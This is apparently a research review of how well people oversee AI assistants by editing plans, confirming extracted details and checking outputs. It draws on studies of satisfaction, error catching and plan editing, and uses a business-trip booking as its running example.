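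The participants were also slightly less likely to adjust the forecasts with the largest errors (60 percent of the time, against 64 percent for the others), and they made smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people make a poor emergency brake. That seems too harsh as a general conclusion, because the participants had no better chance than the model of predicting that a student would score much higher or lower than the profile suggested, and they got no feedback during the task. A traveller checking a booking is in a better position, because they can see that the city is wrong.

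In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge whether answers to economics questions were correct, and told them that the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots. The participants did not systematically favour the economists. Antoniou also reviews earlier studies, the first of which mostly found aversion, while later ones found mixed results or no aversion. Antoniou's participants could not change the answers, so these findings do not contradict the effect of control. But control cannot increase use as much among people who are already willing to use a system. The studies may disagree partly because they compared algorithms with different alternatives, since people seem more reluctant to give up their own judgement than to replace another person's.

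*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a system closer to today's assistants. In groups of three, 243 people played three bargaining games, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, players could choose whether to use help from a language model that bargained better than people did. In one game, an adviser suggested moves that the player could accept, revise or ignore. In another, a coach commented on the player's own plan. In the third, a delegate moved for the player, who could not veto or change its moves.

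When participants were asked which they would want in a future game, 44 percent chose the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted no help. The gap between the adviser and the delegate was smaller in actual use, as 72 percent had used the adviser for at least one proposal and 65 percent had used the delegate.

Only the delegate seemed to improve the outcome. Groups without AI had scored 0.537 in earlier research, on a scale where 1 is the best total a group could reach. Access to the delegate added 0.084, while the adviser added 0.006. But the evidence for the delegate is weak, because its advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = .10).

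Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter": people ignored good suggestions or edited them back towards the cautious trades they would have made anyway. Their figures suggest that ignoring suggestions mattered more than editing them. Among trades that went through, those that began with the AI's help created almost as much value with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). The gap was larger for trades that players proposed without help, which created 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The researchers think the delegate's offers improved the bargaining for everyone. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the model took more than 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, leaving players less time to review its advice.

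### Satisfaction and placebo controls

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, by Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), is one of the few relevant experiments on an assistant for everyday work. They studied a scheduling assistant that detected meeting requests in email and was right only half the time. One version rarely raised false alarms but missed many requests, while the other caught more requests but raised more false alarms. The two versions were equally accurate, but people judged their accuracy very differently and were not equally willing to accept them. Users can dismiss a false alarm in a moment, but they may never learn about a missed request.

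Kocielnik and colleagues also tried several ways of preparing people for the errors, including a slider that let users adjust how readily the assistant flagged a message. They found that this preparation increased acceptance. It's hard to attribute the increase to control alone, because a slider that trades one kind of error for another also warns users to expect errors. People who expect mistakes may be less disappointed by them, whether or not they move the slider.

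A control can have a placebo effect, raising satisfaction because people believe it works even when it doesn't. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), a team led by Kristen Vaccaro gave people settings for a social media feed. Some of the settings worked, and others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were fake.

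Placebo controls suit a feed because nobody can easily tell whether it contains the best possible posts. Similarly, a user who sets "quiet" as a preference and gets a shortlist of three reasonable hotels from an assistant cannot tell whether the setting changed anything. But she would soon notice if she changed a flight from the 22nd to the 21st and the ticket was still for the 22nd.

This makes satisfaction scores hard to interpret. Suppose a company adds an edit button to its assistant and the average rating rises from 3.9 to 4.3. The button may have led to better bookings, or users may simply have liked having it. To find out, a tester could compare a version with no control, one with a control that does nothing, and one with a control that works. The difference between the first two is the placebo effect, and any further gain with the working control comes from what it changes. A fake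 control deceives people, so testers should not use one for anything important, such as payments. A more honest alternative is to record how often people use the real control and check whether the results improve when they do.

The forecasting experiments suggest that the placebo part can be large. Adjusting the forecasts made people more satisfied but didn't make the forecasts more accurate, although the adjustments did take effect. The satisfaction still matters, because people may reasonably value having a say in their own affairs, and a company that wants people to keep using its assistant will care how they feel about it. But if people are more satisfied with an assistant that has an edit button, that isn't evidence that it books better trips.

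### What a survey of chatbot users can show

Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly young students who used chatbots daily, about how they check and correct chatbot output (*Verification Without Distrust*). The table gives each answer's correlation with satisfaction, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| What respondents agreed or disagreed with | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
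| They often ask the chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve an answer | .48 |
| They prefer to approve the chatbot's actions before it does anything automatically | .39 |
| They feel comfortable telling the chatbot when it is wrong | .38 |
| They double-check information before acting on it | .21 |

Pyae finds that satisfaction is more strongly related to intervening to change an output than to checking it. The relationship with checking was even weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when Pyae used a method that compares only the ranking of people's answers. Checking alone may do little for satisfaction because finding an error is unpleasant and doesn't fix it.

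The survey cannot show that changing an output makes people more satisfied. Satisfaction could instead affect whether people change outputs, since those who like a chatbot may keep working with it while those who dislike it give up after the first poor answer. Skill could also explain the link, because people who write clear instructions will get more out of a second attempt and be happier with the chatbot. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, which raises all their scores. Pyae acknowledges that collecting everything in one questionnaire probably inflated the relationships.

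Two of the questions also do not measure what people do. Someone can feel comfortable correcting a chatbot without ever having done so, and respondents who prefer to approve automatic actions may never have used a chatbot that takes them. The .39 therefore does not show whether people enjoy answering approval requests. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants that do or do not ask for approval.

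Respondents rated their satisfaction at 4.22 out of 5 on average but their sense of control at only 3.33. To Pyae, this suggests that good results alone do not make people feel in control. The moderate correlation between the two ratings (.32) is better evidence for this than the gap between the averages, because a 4 for satisfaction and a 4 for control may not mean the same thing.

### When people and AI do better together

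A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. The best-known one on this subject is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Its first author, Michelle Vaccaro, is not the Kristen Vaccaro who studied placebo controls. The team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. In both, the researchers express results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a small correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one side did better by half a standard deviation.

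| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain over people alone is relevant if the traveller would otherwise book her own trip. If she would otherwise let the assistant book it unsupervised, the relevant comparison is with the assistant alone, and her involvement could make the result worse.

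Results varied widely around the average. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations showed performance losses in decision-making tasks and gains in content-creation tasks. They did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarizes the analysis, reports no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

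The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that people are getting worse at working with AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and when Vaccaro and colleagues left out experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. The comparison is also a little unfair to the combination, because it uses whichever score was higher, the person's or the AI's. When the two are about equally good, that higher score is partly due to luck.

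The update has its own weaknesses. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, so the AI systems in these experiments are older than the best assistants available now. As assistants improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and the earlier analysis found that human involvement hurt results the most on such tasks.

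Neither analysis isolates the effect of editing. The experiments included many ways of working with AI, from taking its advice to splitting up a job, and the researchers excluded studies that measured only how people felt. In the update, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because experiments with divided work may also have differed in other ways. For the Charlotte trip, the traveller could settle the date and budget while the assistant searches for flights, instead of both judging the same list.

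People may also need feedback on when their changes help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 studies behind the 2024 results, reports that human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint performance when people also got this feedback, and with worse performance when they did not. Few of the studies gave feedback, so the average may underestimate what people can achieve with practice. An assistant could give some of this feedback, for example by telling the traveller that the later flight she switched to landed after her meeting had started.

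The average loss is not inevitable. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. People and AI made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out when the researchers combined their answers. Nobody had to decide whether to overrule the AI, so the result is weak evidence of how well a single user would do that. But it suggests that users add most where they are likely to catch errors the assistant would miss, such as a date that differs from the one agreed by phone.

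## Checking the details an assistant has extracted

The traveller to Charlotte can correct a wrong date before the booking only if the assistant shows her the date it picked. She also has to notice the error, which is hard when a booking for the 21st looks just as plausible as one for the 22nd.

### From a conversation to a tool call

Developers give the language model behind an assistant a description of each tool it can use. The description names the tool, explains its purpose and lists its fields, including those the model must always fill. Part of the description for the flight booking might look like this:

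```
book_reservation: book a flight for the user
  date       required   YYYY-MM-DD, the local date of departure
  cabin      required   economy or business
  insurance  required   yes or no
```

The model reads the conversation and this description, then writes a tool call with a value in each required field. Sometimes it only has to copy a value. In an example from *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026), a user asks about transaction T1001 and the model puts "T1001" in the transaction field of a payment-status tool. Most details of a trip need more interpretation. If the client writes "a week on Wednesday would suit me better", the model has to check when the client wrote this, count forward, and conclude that the new date replaces the old one.

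The wording of field descriptions can matter a great deal. *EVISTREAMS* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts data from medical studies. Users can add hints, rules and examples to each field, such as a rule to record the number of people analysed, not the number enrolled. These additions usually improved accuracy only slightly, but without them one model's score on a form about cancer tests fell from 0.724 to 0.247, where 1 is perfect. For the Charlotte trip, "date" alone could mean the date of the flight or of the meeting.

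Speech recognition can also introduce errors before the model interprets anything. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant from Hippocratic AI that talks to patients by phone and fills in forms from their answers. Speech recognition can turn the Spanish "sí" (yes) into the letter C. The model may then attach an answer to the wrong question or keep a detail the patient has since corrected. If a required detail, like the traveller's insurance, never came up, an assistant may guess it instead of asking.

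An error in one detail can cause errors in others. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a power company's call centre where the software uses the customer's address to choose a power supply unit. If the address is wrong, the unit is wrong too, and the job may go to the wrong place.

Software can catch some errors without the user. It can reject a return flight that leaves before the outward one, or detect that "Wednesday 21 May" is wrong for 2024, when the 21st was a Tuesday. But both the 21st and the 22nd are valid dates, so only the traveller or her client can say which one they agreed on. The traveller can give the assistant the right date while it is collecting the details, or correct it when the assistant shows her the completed fields.

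### An experiment with a business-trip request

Hennekeuser and colleagues tested whether people feel differently about an assistant that asks them to confirm the details. The participants were employed adults in Germany who were each paid €2. Each played an employee called Anna Schneider and asked a German-language chatbot to file a request for a business trip from Hamburg to Munich on 30 September 2025.

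One version of the chatbot filed the request as soon as it had inferred enough details from the conversation. In the other version, software intercepted the tool call, and the chatbot had to list the details it had inferred and get the participant's agreement before filing. Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot, their own autonomy, and how transparent, easy to use and useful the chatbot was.

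The two versions differed slightly when the researchers analysed the five ratings together (p = .047), but no single rating differed significantly after they corrected for the number of tests. They do not report the average ratings for each version, so it is unclear which one people preferred.

A second analysis combined the chatbot version with participants' gender, year of birth and the interactions between these. Together, these explained only 3.5 percent of the variance in the ratings, so the version alone explained less. Age and gender had clearer effects. Age was related to ratings of transparency and usefulness, and gender to ratings of usefulness.

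Hennekeuser and colleagues conclude that confirmation affects the experience as a whole, though it has no clear effect on any one part of it. A p-value just below .05 is weak evidence for that conclusion. It seems more likely that confirmation made little difference to how people felt about this chatbot. With about 230 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation in any one rating.

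The study's abstract gives 451 participants, while the analysis uses 462. The two versions ran in separate phases. The researchers invited people to one phase or the other at random, but anything else that changed between the phases could have affected the ratings. The travel requests were part of a role-play and had no consequences for the participants, whereas the students who objected when an assistant emailed a professor without asking had seen it contact somebody outside the conversation.

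The experiment measured people's perceptions, not how many errors they caught. Confirmation could be worthwhile even if nobody enjoys it, if it prevents wrong bookings. The chatbot probably made some mistakes, because it used a small language model that scored only 55 percent on a public test of tool calling. The system stored every conversation and tool call, so the experiment could have counted how many wrong details got through in each version.

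### Whether people catch wrong details

The most direct evidence comes from forms that software fills in for people to check. Qin and colleagues interviewed 13 employees at the call centre, where an AI assistant transcribes calls and fills in parts of a form. The employees valued it as a note-taker, especially when customers spoke quickly. But it confused words that sound alike and broke phone numbers into pieces, which one employee had to enter by hand. Another said that accepting its suggested address details without checking them would lead to many errors.

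These employees had a large advantage because they had just heard the customer and could compare the form with what they remembered. Even so, checking was not always worth the effort. One said that trimming the AI's description of a problem might have taken longer than typing it themselves. The interviews don't show how many wrong details the employees missed, since people can't report errors they never noticed.

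Checking takes longer when the reviewer has to look for the right answer. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) asked 13 clinical research coordinators to extract information from clinical trial protocols, long documents that set out how each trial will run. Each coordinator filled in an empty spreadsheet for one protocol, and corrected and completed one that AI had already filled in for another. The median time they reported was 150 minutes with the empty spreadsheet and 90 minutes with the one filled in by AI.

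In a separate test on nearly all of the protocols, the researchers scored the same AI system without any human review. Comparing the two sets of results gives a rough idea of what the coordinators' review added. The scores, out of 100, measure how much of the reference answer each version captured.

| Information | Coordinator alone | AI alone | AI, then coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects and how to report them | 45.5 | 78.0 | 76.3 |
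| General information | 74.2 | 76.1 | 80.1 |
| Who may take part | 97.0 | 77.6 | 94.3 |
| Treatments | 55.5 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| Requirements for trial sites | 49.3 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| Schedule of visits | 66.0 | 71.3 | 68.6 |

In five of the six categories, the reviewed version scored within about four points of the AI alone. Review seems to have helped substantially only with the rules on who may take part, which coordinators extracted almost perfectly without the AI. Perhaps they corrected the AI where they could easily find the answer and otherwise accepted most of what it gave them.

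This comparison is only suggestive, because each human score is based on 5 to 11 tasks and the tasks did not all use the same protocols. Also, a language model did the scoring, and all three researchers work for the company that built the system. The study does show that working by hand does not guarantee accuracy. Coordinators who started with an empty spreadsheet left difficult fields blank, and one copied the drug name "TPI 287" as "TPI 28".

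A study of debt-collection cases in Los Angeles provides better evidence that people can catch an AI's mistakes. Courts issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, and someone has to check that the company's paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students 12 cases each, with about 55 pages of documents per case. In half of the reviews, the student also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the documents.

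The students with AI help were right 5.3 percentage points more often than those without it and spent 26 percent less time on each requirement. They found about 75 of 89 defects, compared with about 67 for the students without help, based on the published rates. Most of this gain came from one requirement, that the company must not ask for more than it had originally claimed. On the debtor's address, students with help found 12 of the 19 defects and those without it found 13, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

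Worledge and colleagues also found that the students caught most of the AI's mistakes but followed some of its wrong recommendations on questions that students without help had answered correctly. The students had many advantages over someone approving a booking. They had 80 minutes of training, a list of specific questions to answer and up to 10 minutes per case, compared with about four minutes for the court's own attorneys. Defects were also common enough to keep the students alert.

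People may not want to check at all. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested an AI tool for writing literature reviews that stops at several points for the researcher to approve or correct its work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. Another 19 said they had little trust in unchecked output, and the other 22 were in the middle. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, and the study did not test whether those who said they would trust the tool would have missed errors. But a mandatory check will achieve little if a third of users see no need for it.

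Doctors and nurses often choose not to use AI drafts of their replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4 percent of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that received no response, so much of the reading was wasted. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world trials, and clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts they used. Many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measurements of their time showed no consistent saving.

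Clinicians who edit drafts frequently may still miss dangerous errors. They may only be shortening a draft or changing its tone, and a fluent reply can still contain the wrong dose. Missing information can also be hard to notice. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), Dartmouth researchers who analysed more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often lacked clinical context. A clinician who knows the patient can add that context, but has to remember it, because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing.

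### When errors are rare

Reviewers find fewer errors per hour as an assistant improves. Mukherjee and colleagues report two audits from late 2025, in which human experts rechecked every form field in a random 2.5 percent of Hippocratic AI's calls. The experts corrected about one field in 850 (0.117 percent) in one audit and one in 590 (0.17 percent) in the other.

These errors remained after several other checks. During the call, the assistant reads important values such as names, dates and medications back to the patient and saves only those the patient confirms. Software then goes through the whole transcript again and compares the results. The company reports a form-filling error rate of 15 percent for its main language model alone and 0.5 percent for the full system, so an assistant without such checks could make many more errors than the audits found. The audits may also slightly undercount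 errors, since the experts could have missed some.

Let *N* be the number of fields a person reviews, *e* the share that are wrong, and *m* the share of wrong fields that the reviewer misses. Then:

```
errors caught = N × e × (1 − m)
errors missed = N × e × m
```

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 fields at five seconds each, which takes almost 14 hours, and misses 30 percent of the errors. The five seconds and the 30 percent are illustrative.

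| Share of fields that are wrong | Wrong fields | Caught | Missed | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.117% | 11.7 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.17% | 17 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 1.2 hours |
| 5% | 500 | 350 | 150 | 2.4 minutes |

Whether more than an hour is too long depends on how much an error would cost. If the traveller values her time at $30 an hour, a five-second check takes about 4 cents' worth of it. At the audited error rates, checking the date saves her 24 to 35 cents on average if a wrong date would waste a $295 ticket. Checking the seat saves her about 2 cents on average if avoiding the wrong seat is worth $20 to her. On these figures, she should check the date every time but not the seat.

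The miss rate will probably rise above 30 percent, though. Someone who takes one trip a month and checks five details each time would see an error about once in 10 to 14 years. After a few years without finding one, she may develop approval fatigue and approve the details unread, so the check would take less time but catch almost nothing.

Reviewers can also change correct details to wrong ones. These new errors matter little when 5 percent of fields are wrong, but a great deal when almost all are right. If the reviewer in the example wrongly changes one in every 1,000 correct fields, that adds about 10 errors, roughly as many as the review removes at the audited rates. An assistant can reduce this risk by asking about a change that conflicts with the source, for example if the user enters the 12th when every email has the 21st or 22nd.

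Errors may also be spread unevenly across calls. If each form had 20 fields and errors occurred independently, between 2 and 3 percent of calls would contain at least one error, but the experts found errors in only 0.58 and 0.44 percent. Unless the forms were very short, wrong fields must often have occurred together. A traveller who finds one wrong detail should therefore check the others, even those she would normally skip.

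### Summaries, fields, quotations and flags

An assistant can show extracted details as a summary to approve, as editable fields, with a source quotation beside each value, or with flags on uncertain values. These studies suggest which errors each design is likely to reveal, but none compared all four on the same task.

A summary is the quickest to read, and it works well if the user already knows the right answers. The traveller will probably notice "Charleston" instead of "Charlotte". She may miss a wrong date in the middle of a long sentence, and if she catches it, she has to explain the correction to the assistant and check that it understood. Hippocratic AI's assistant avoids part of this problem by confirming important values individually, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't report how many errors this prevents.

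Editable fields show each value separately and let the user fix one directly. They help only if editing is easy. At the call centre, clicking the address field opened a window with several steps, and employees had to go through it again to make a correction. Related values also need to change together. If the traveller changes her flight date, the assistant has to search for flights again and move the hotel booking, or the correction will create a new error.

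Source quotations help when the user does not remember the answer or never knew it. In the court study, students could read the relevant sentence instead of searching through 55 pages. Before writing its recommendation, the system picked out quotations and discarded any it could not find in the original documents, so it could not support a claim with an invented quotation. The study had no group that saw recommendations without quotations, so it does not show how much the quotations contributed. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which evidence that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong answers, while explanations of an AI's reasoning sometimes increased it.

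A genuine quotation can still support the wrong value. "See you on the 21st" may be an exact quotation from an email that the client later corrected. Kosuri and colleagues' system shows a quotation and page number beside each value. They reviewed 1,003 disagreements between AI-extracted values and reference data, in a sample chosen to contain many errors. About 300 were real mistakes by the AI. In 160 of these mistakes, it had taken a value from the wrong context, such as another treatment group or time point. In 138, it had left out a row or reported a value as missing when the study gave it. Quotations are little help with omissions, because the AI has nothing to quote.

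Flagging uncertain values saves the most time, but only if most of the errors are among the flagged values. Suppose flags cover 5 percent of the 10,000 fields and 60 percent of the errors. At an error rate of 0.17 percent, a reviewer checking only the flagged fields would catch about 7 errors in 42 minutes, or one every 6 minutes. Another 7 errors would go unflagged, and users might assume that values without a flag are correct.

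Babaeipour and colleagues provide a small test of whether an AI's confidence ratings help identify its errors. To prepare their reference answers, they had a language model choose or write the best answer for each item and rate its confidence. Human experts disagreed with 5 of the 40 answers with the lowest ratings and with none of 24 others chosen at random. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show how many errors people would miss if they checked only the low-confidence answers.

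False alarms are a risk too. The call-centre assistant also labelled customers' emotions, and it sometimes mistook a normal speaking volume for a bad attitude. Most employees ignored these labels. If an assistant flags every date, its users will probably learn to ignore the flags as well.

The designs work better in combination. Before it books the trip to Charlotte, the assistant could show these fields, each of which the traveller can edit:

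```
From       Boston
To         Charlotte
Date       Wed 22 May   CHECK: the thread also mentions Tue 21 May
                        "Could we move it to the 22nd?" (client, 14 May)
Cabin      Business     "We pay for business class" (manager, 3 May)
Insurance  No           CHECK: nobody mentioned insurance
```

The flag on the date shows the traveller that there was a choice, and the quotation shows why the assistant chose the 22nd. The flag on insurance marks a value that no one supplied. She can probably skip checking the cities, because she would notice a wrong one at a glance.

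Any value on the screen may influence the user's judgement. In the system that Kosuri and colleagues describe, two people review each medical study without seeing each other's answers, but both see the AI's answer first, so both could accept the same mistake. A travel assistant could instead ask "What date is your meeting?" before it shows its own answer, then point out any difference. Islam and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompting people to think about a problem made them less likely to accept an AI's wrong advice. Typing the date takes a few seconds longer than approving it, so this only makes sense for the one or two details that could ruin a trip if they were wrong.

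## Reviewing and editing the assistant's plan

A trip can go wrong even when every detail of the booking is right, because the assistant may leave out a step or take one the user doesn't want. To catch these errors before the assistant acts, the user has to see its plan.

To draft a plan, the assistant gives its language model the request and a description of the available tools, and asks for a list of steps. For the trip to Charlotte, the list might be:

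```
1. Search for flights from Boston to Charlotte on 22 May
2. Book a business-class flight
3. Reserve a hotel near the client's office and add the trip to the calendar
4. Email the client the arrival time
```

The traveller might reword step 2 to ask for an afternoon flight, add a step where the assistant shows her the hotels first, or delete step 4 because she would rather write to the client herself. She might also split step 3, which contains two actions, because some assistants turn each step into exactly one tool call and would book the hotel without creating the calendar entry.

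In Magentic-UI, users can edit the plan's steps directly or type a request for a change, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a charger for a Surface laptop. A plan to look on Amazon is reasonable, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger. Because the request is clear, the assistant has no reason to ask a question, so the user finds the problem only by reading the plan.

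### An experiment with six everyday tasks

Finding a mistake in a plan can be hard. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well 248 people recruited online could do it. Each participant worked through six tasks with an assistant that acted in a simulation: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Nine people in a pilot had rated the first three tasks as riskier. Those three also had flawed plans, while the other three had sound ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of a flawed plan.

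About half the participants could add, delete, reword and split steps before the assistant started, and the rest had to use the plan as drafted. In each half, about one in two people could supervise the execution. They saw each tool call before it ran and could accept it, ask the assistant to try again, or fill in a different call themselves, but they could not go back and change the plan. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

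The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. A plan scored 1 if it left out part of the request, 2 if it covered everything but broke the required format, 3 if a step would lead to the wrong action, 4 if a detail was missing or wrong, and 5 if it was complete. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Their calibrated trust in each plan was then:

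```
1  if they trusted a plan rated 5
1  if they distrusted a plan rated below 5
0  otherwise
```

Calibrated trust in the execution was measured the same way, but using whether the final result was correct instead of the rating. The averages range from 0 to 1.

### The credit-card payment

In the credit-card task, the user wanted to know the debt on a card ending in 12345, pay $12,000 towards it from savings, and then see what would be due in the next 30 days. The assistant's plan had three main steps, which matched the three parts of the request:

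```
1. Inquire about the credit card debt amount
2. Deduct funds to repay the credit card debt
3. Check the credit card's future outstanding bills
```

The plan is missing a step, although it looks complete. The assistant needed the full card number and had only the last five digits, so it should have looked up the card first. Instead, it put "12345" in the field for the card that would receive the $12,000.

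Of the participants who could change nothing, 79 percent trusted this plan after reading it. Those who could only supervise could correct each call as it came up, but 89 percent of them trusted the plan before they started. People who could edit the plan had the simplest fix, adding the missing step, but few can have done so, because the plan's average quality fell from 3.0 to 2.9 in both editing groups. The final result was correct for 78 percent of people who could change nothing, 72 percent of those who only supervised, 66 percent of those who only edited, and 75 percent of those who did both. None of these differences was statistically significant.

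These success rates are surprisingly high, because the paper's appendix states that the assistant could not complete the task correctly without the card's full number. He and colleagues do not reconcile the two. If the success rates are right, most people who trusted the plan got what they wanted, yet the formula counts their trust as a mistake. By contrast, the plan for the Japan trip was rated 5, so trusting it counted as correct, but the assistant then usually chose the wrong itinerary. Calibrated trust in the plan therefore measures agreement with the researchers' rating of the text, and that rating does not always predict the outcome.

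### When editing helped and when it did harm

The table shows how the ratings and results varied across the six tasks. It gives both editing groups' average ratings where they differed.

| Task | Plan as drafted | Plan after editing | Correct: no control | Correct: supervised only | Correct: edited only | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
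| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing clearly improved only the currency plan. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, but the assistant had put both transactions in one step. It could make only one tool call per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Supervising the calls could not fix this because there was no second call to correct. Splitting the step fixed it, but only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit got a correct result, although the tutorial had explained the one-call limit. An assistant that can make several calls per step wouldn't have this fault.

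On average, editing made plans slightly but significantly worse. Some of this was inevitable, because a plan rated 5 can only stay the same or go down. Damage to the alarm plan also contributed, and people who could edit that plan ended up with the right alarms significantly less often.

The experiment does not show exactly how people spoiled good plans, but deletions may be part of the reason. Participants used the delete button 394 times, added a step 183 times and split one 126 times. Several found the plans too detailed, but the smaller sub-steps held details, such as times and dates, that the assistant needed for its tool calls. Someone shortening a plan could easily have deleted a necessary detail. The researchers had also just taught participants to edit and offered them five pence for each high-quality plan, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. Participants asked for an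 undo button, which would have helped with accidental changes.

Supervising the execution helped most with the Japan trip, where the plan was fine and the mistake came later. Even then, fewer than a quarter of the people who supervised got the right itinerary. He and colleagues report that people who both edited and supervised got correct results most often overall, but they beat people with no control by only two percentage points, a difference that was not significant.

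A good plan did not guarantee a good result either. The assistant failed on about a third of the plans rated 5, nearly always because it filled in a detail wrongly or could not produce a valid tool call. Serious faults in a plan lowered this assistant's success rate far more than minor ones. It succeeded with 59 percent of plans rated 3 or 4, but with only 1.8 percent of those rated 1 or 2.

### Why people trusted flawed plans

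Calibrated trust in the plans averaged 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Since half of the six plans were sound, a person could score 0.50 by trusting them all without reading them. The published rates for people who could not edit the plans suggest that they trusted flawed and sound plans about equally often, roughly 87 percent of the time.

Editing the plan did not improve calibrated trust, and for the alarms it significantly lowered that trust, probably because some people made the plan worse and still trusted it. In the questionnaire at the end, neither editing nor supervising significantly changed how much participants said they trusted the assistant.

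The researchers attribute the misplaced trust to how plausible the plans looked. Each had a clear structure and repeated most of the user's request, so a reader who compared the plan with the request would find everything covered. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." The faults involved tool requirements, such as a full card number or a separate step for each transaction. Participants could open a description of the tools, but would still have had to work out how the assistant would turn each sentence into a tool call. The researchers suggest showing the predicted call beside each step, which would at least have shown the user "12345" before the payment.

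People were somewhat better at judging finished results than plans. Among participants who couldn't change anything, calibrated trust in the execution averaged 0.66, while trusting every result would have scored 0.54. In the currency task, 89 percent of this group had trusted the plan, but only about half still trusted the outcome after seeing the assistant make one transaction instead of two. A missing action seems easier to notice in a record of what the assistant did than in a plan, at least when the record is this short.

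The benefit was modest, and people who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Supervising the execution also increased effort. The group that did both took so much longer that the researchers paid them for 10 minutes beyond the expected 30. Editing lowered people's confidence in the plan, and supervising lowered their confidence in the execution. These drops would have been useful if they had been larger for the flawed plans, but the calibrated trust scores don't show that they were.

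### Changing the plan during the work

Participants in that experiment had to settle the plan before they saw any results. One suggested a cycle of planning, testing, observing and returning to the plan instead. Cocoa, a document editor for scientists with a built-in AI agent, works this way. Its users can reword a step after seeing what an earlier one produced, and if the change makes later steps obsolete, the agent drafts new ones. They can also assign any step to themselves, such as choosing the first few papers for a literature search, and the agent waits while they do it.

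In a study by Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), 16 researchers used the Cocoa system for one question from their own work and a chat window with the same agent for another. They rated how easily they could steer each system on a scale of 1 to 5. The median was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat (p = .005), and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat. One participant explained that the chat had no concrete steps to go back to when something went wrong. The two systems did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful participants found the output.

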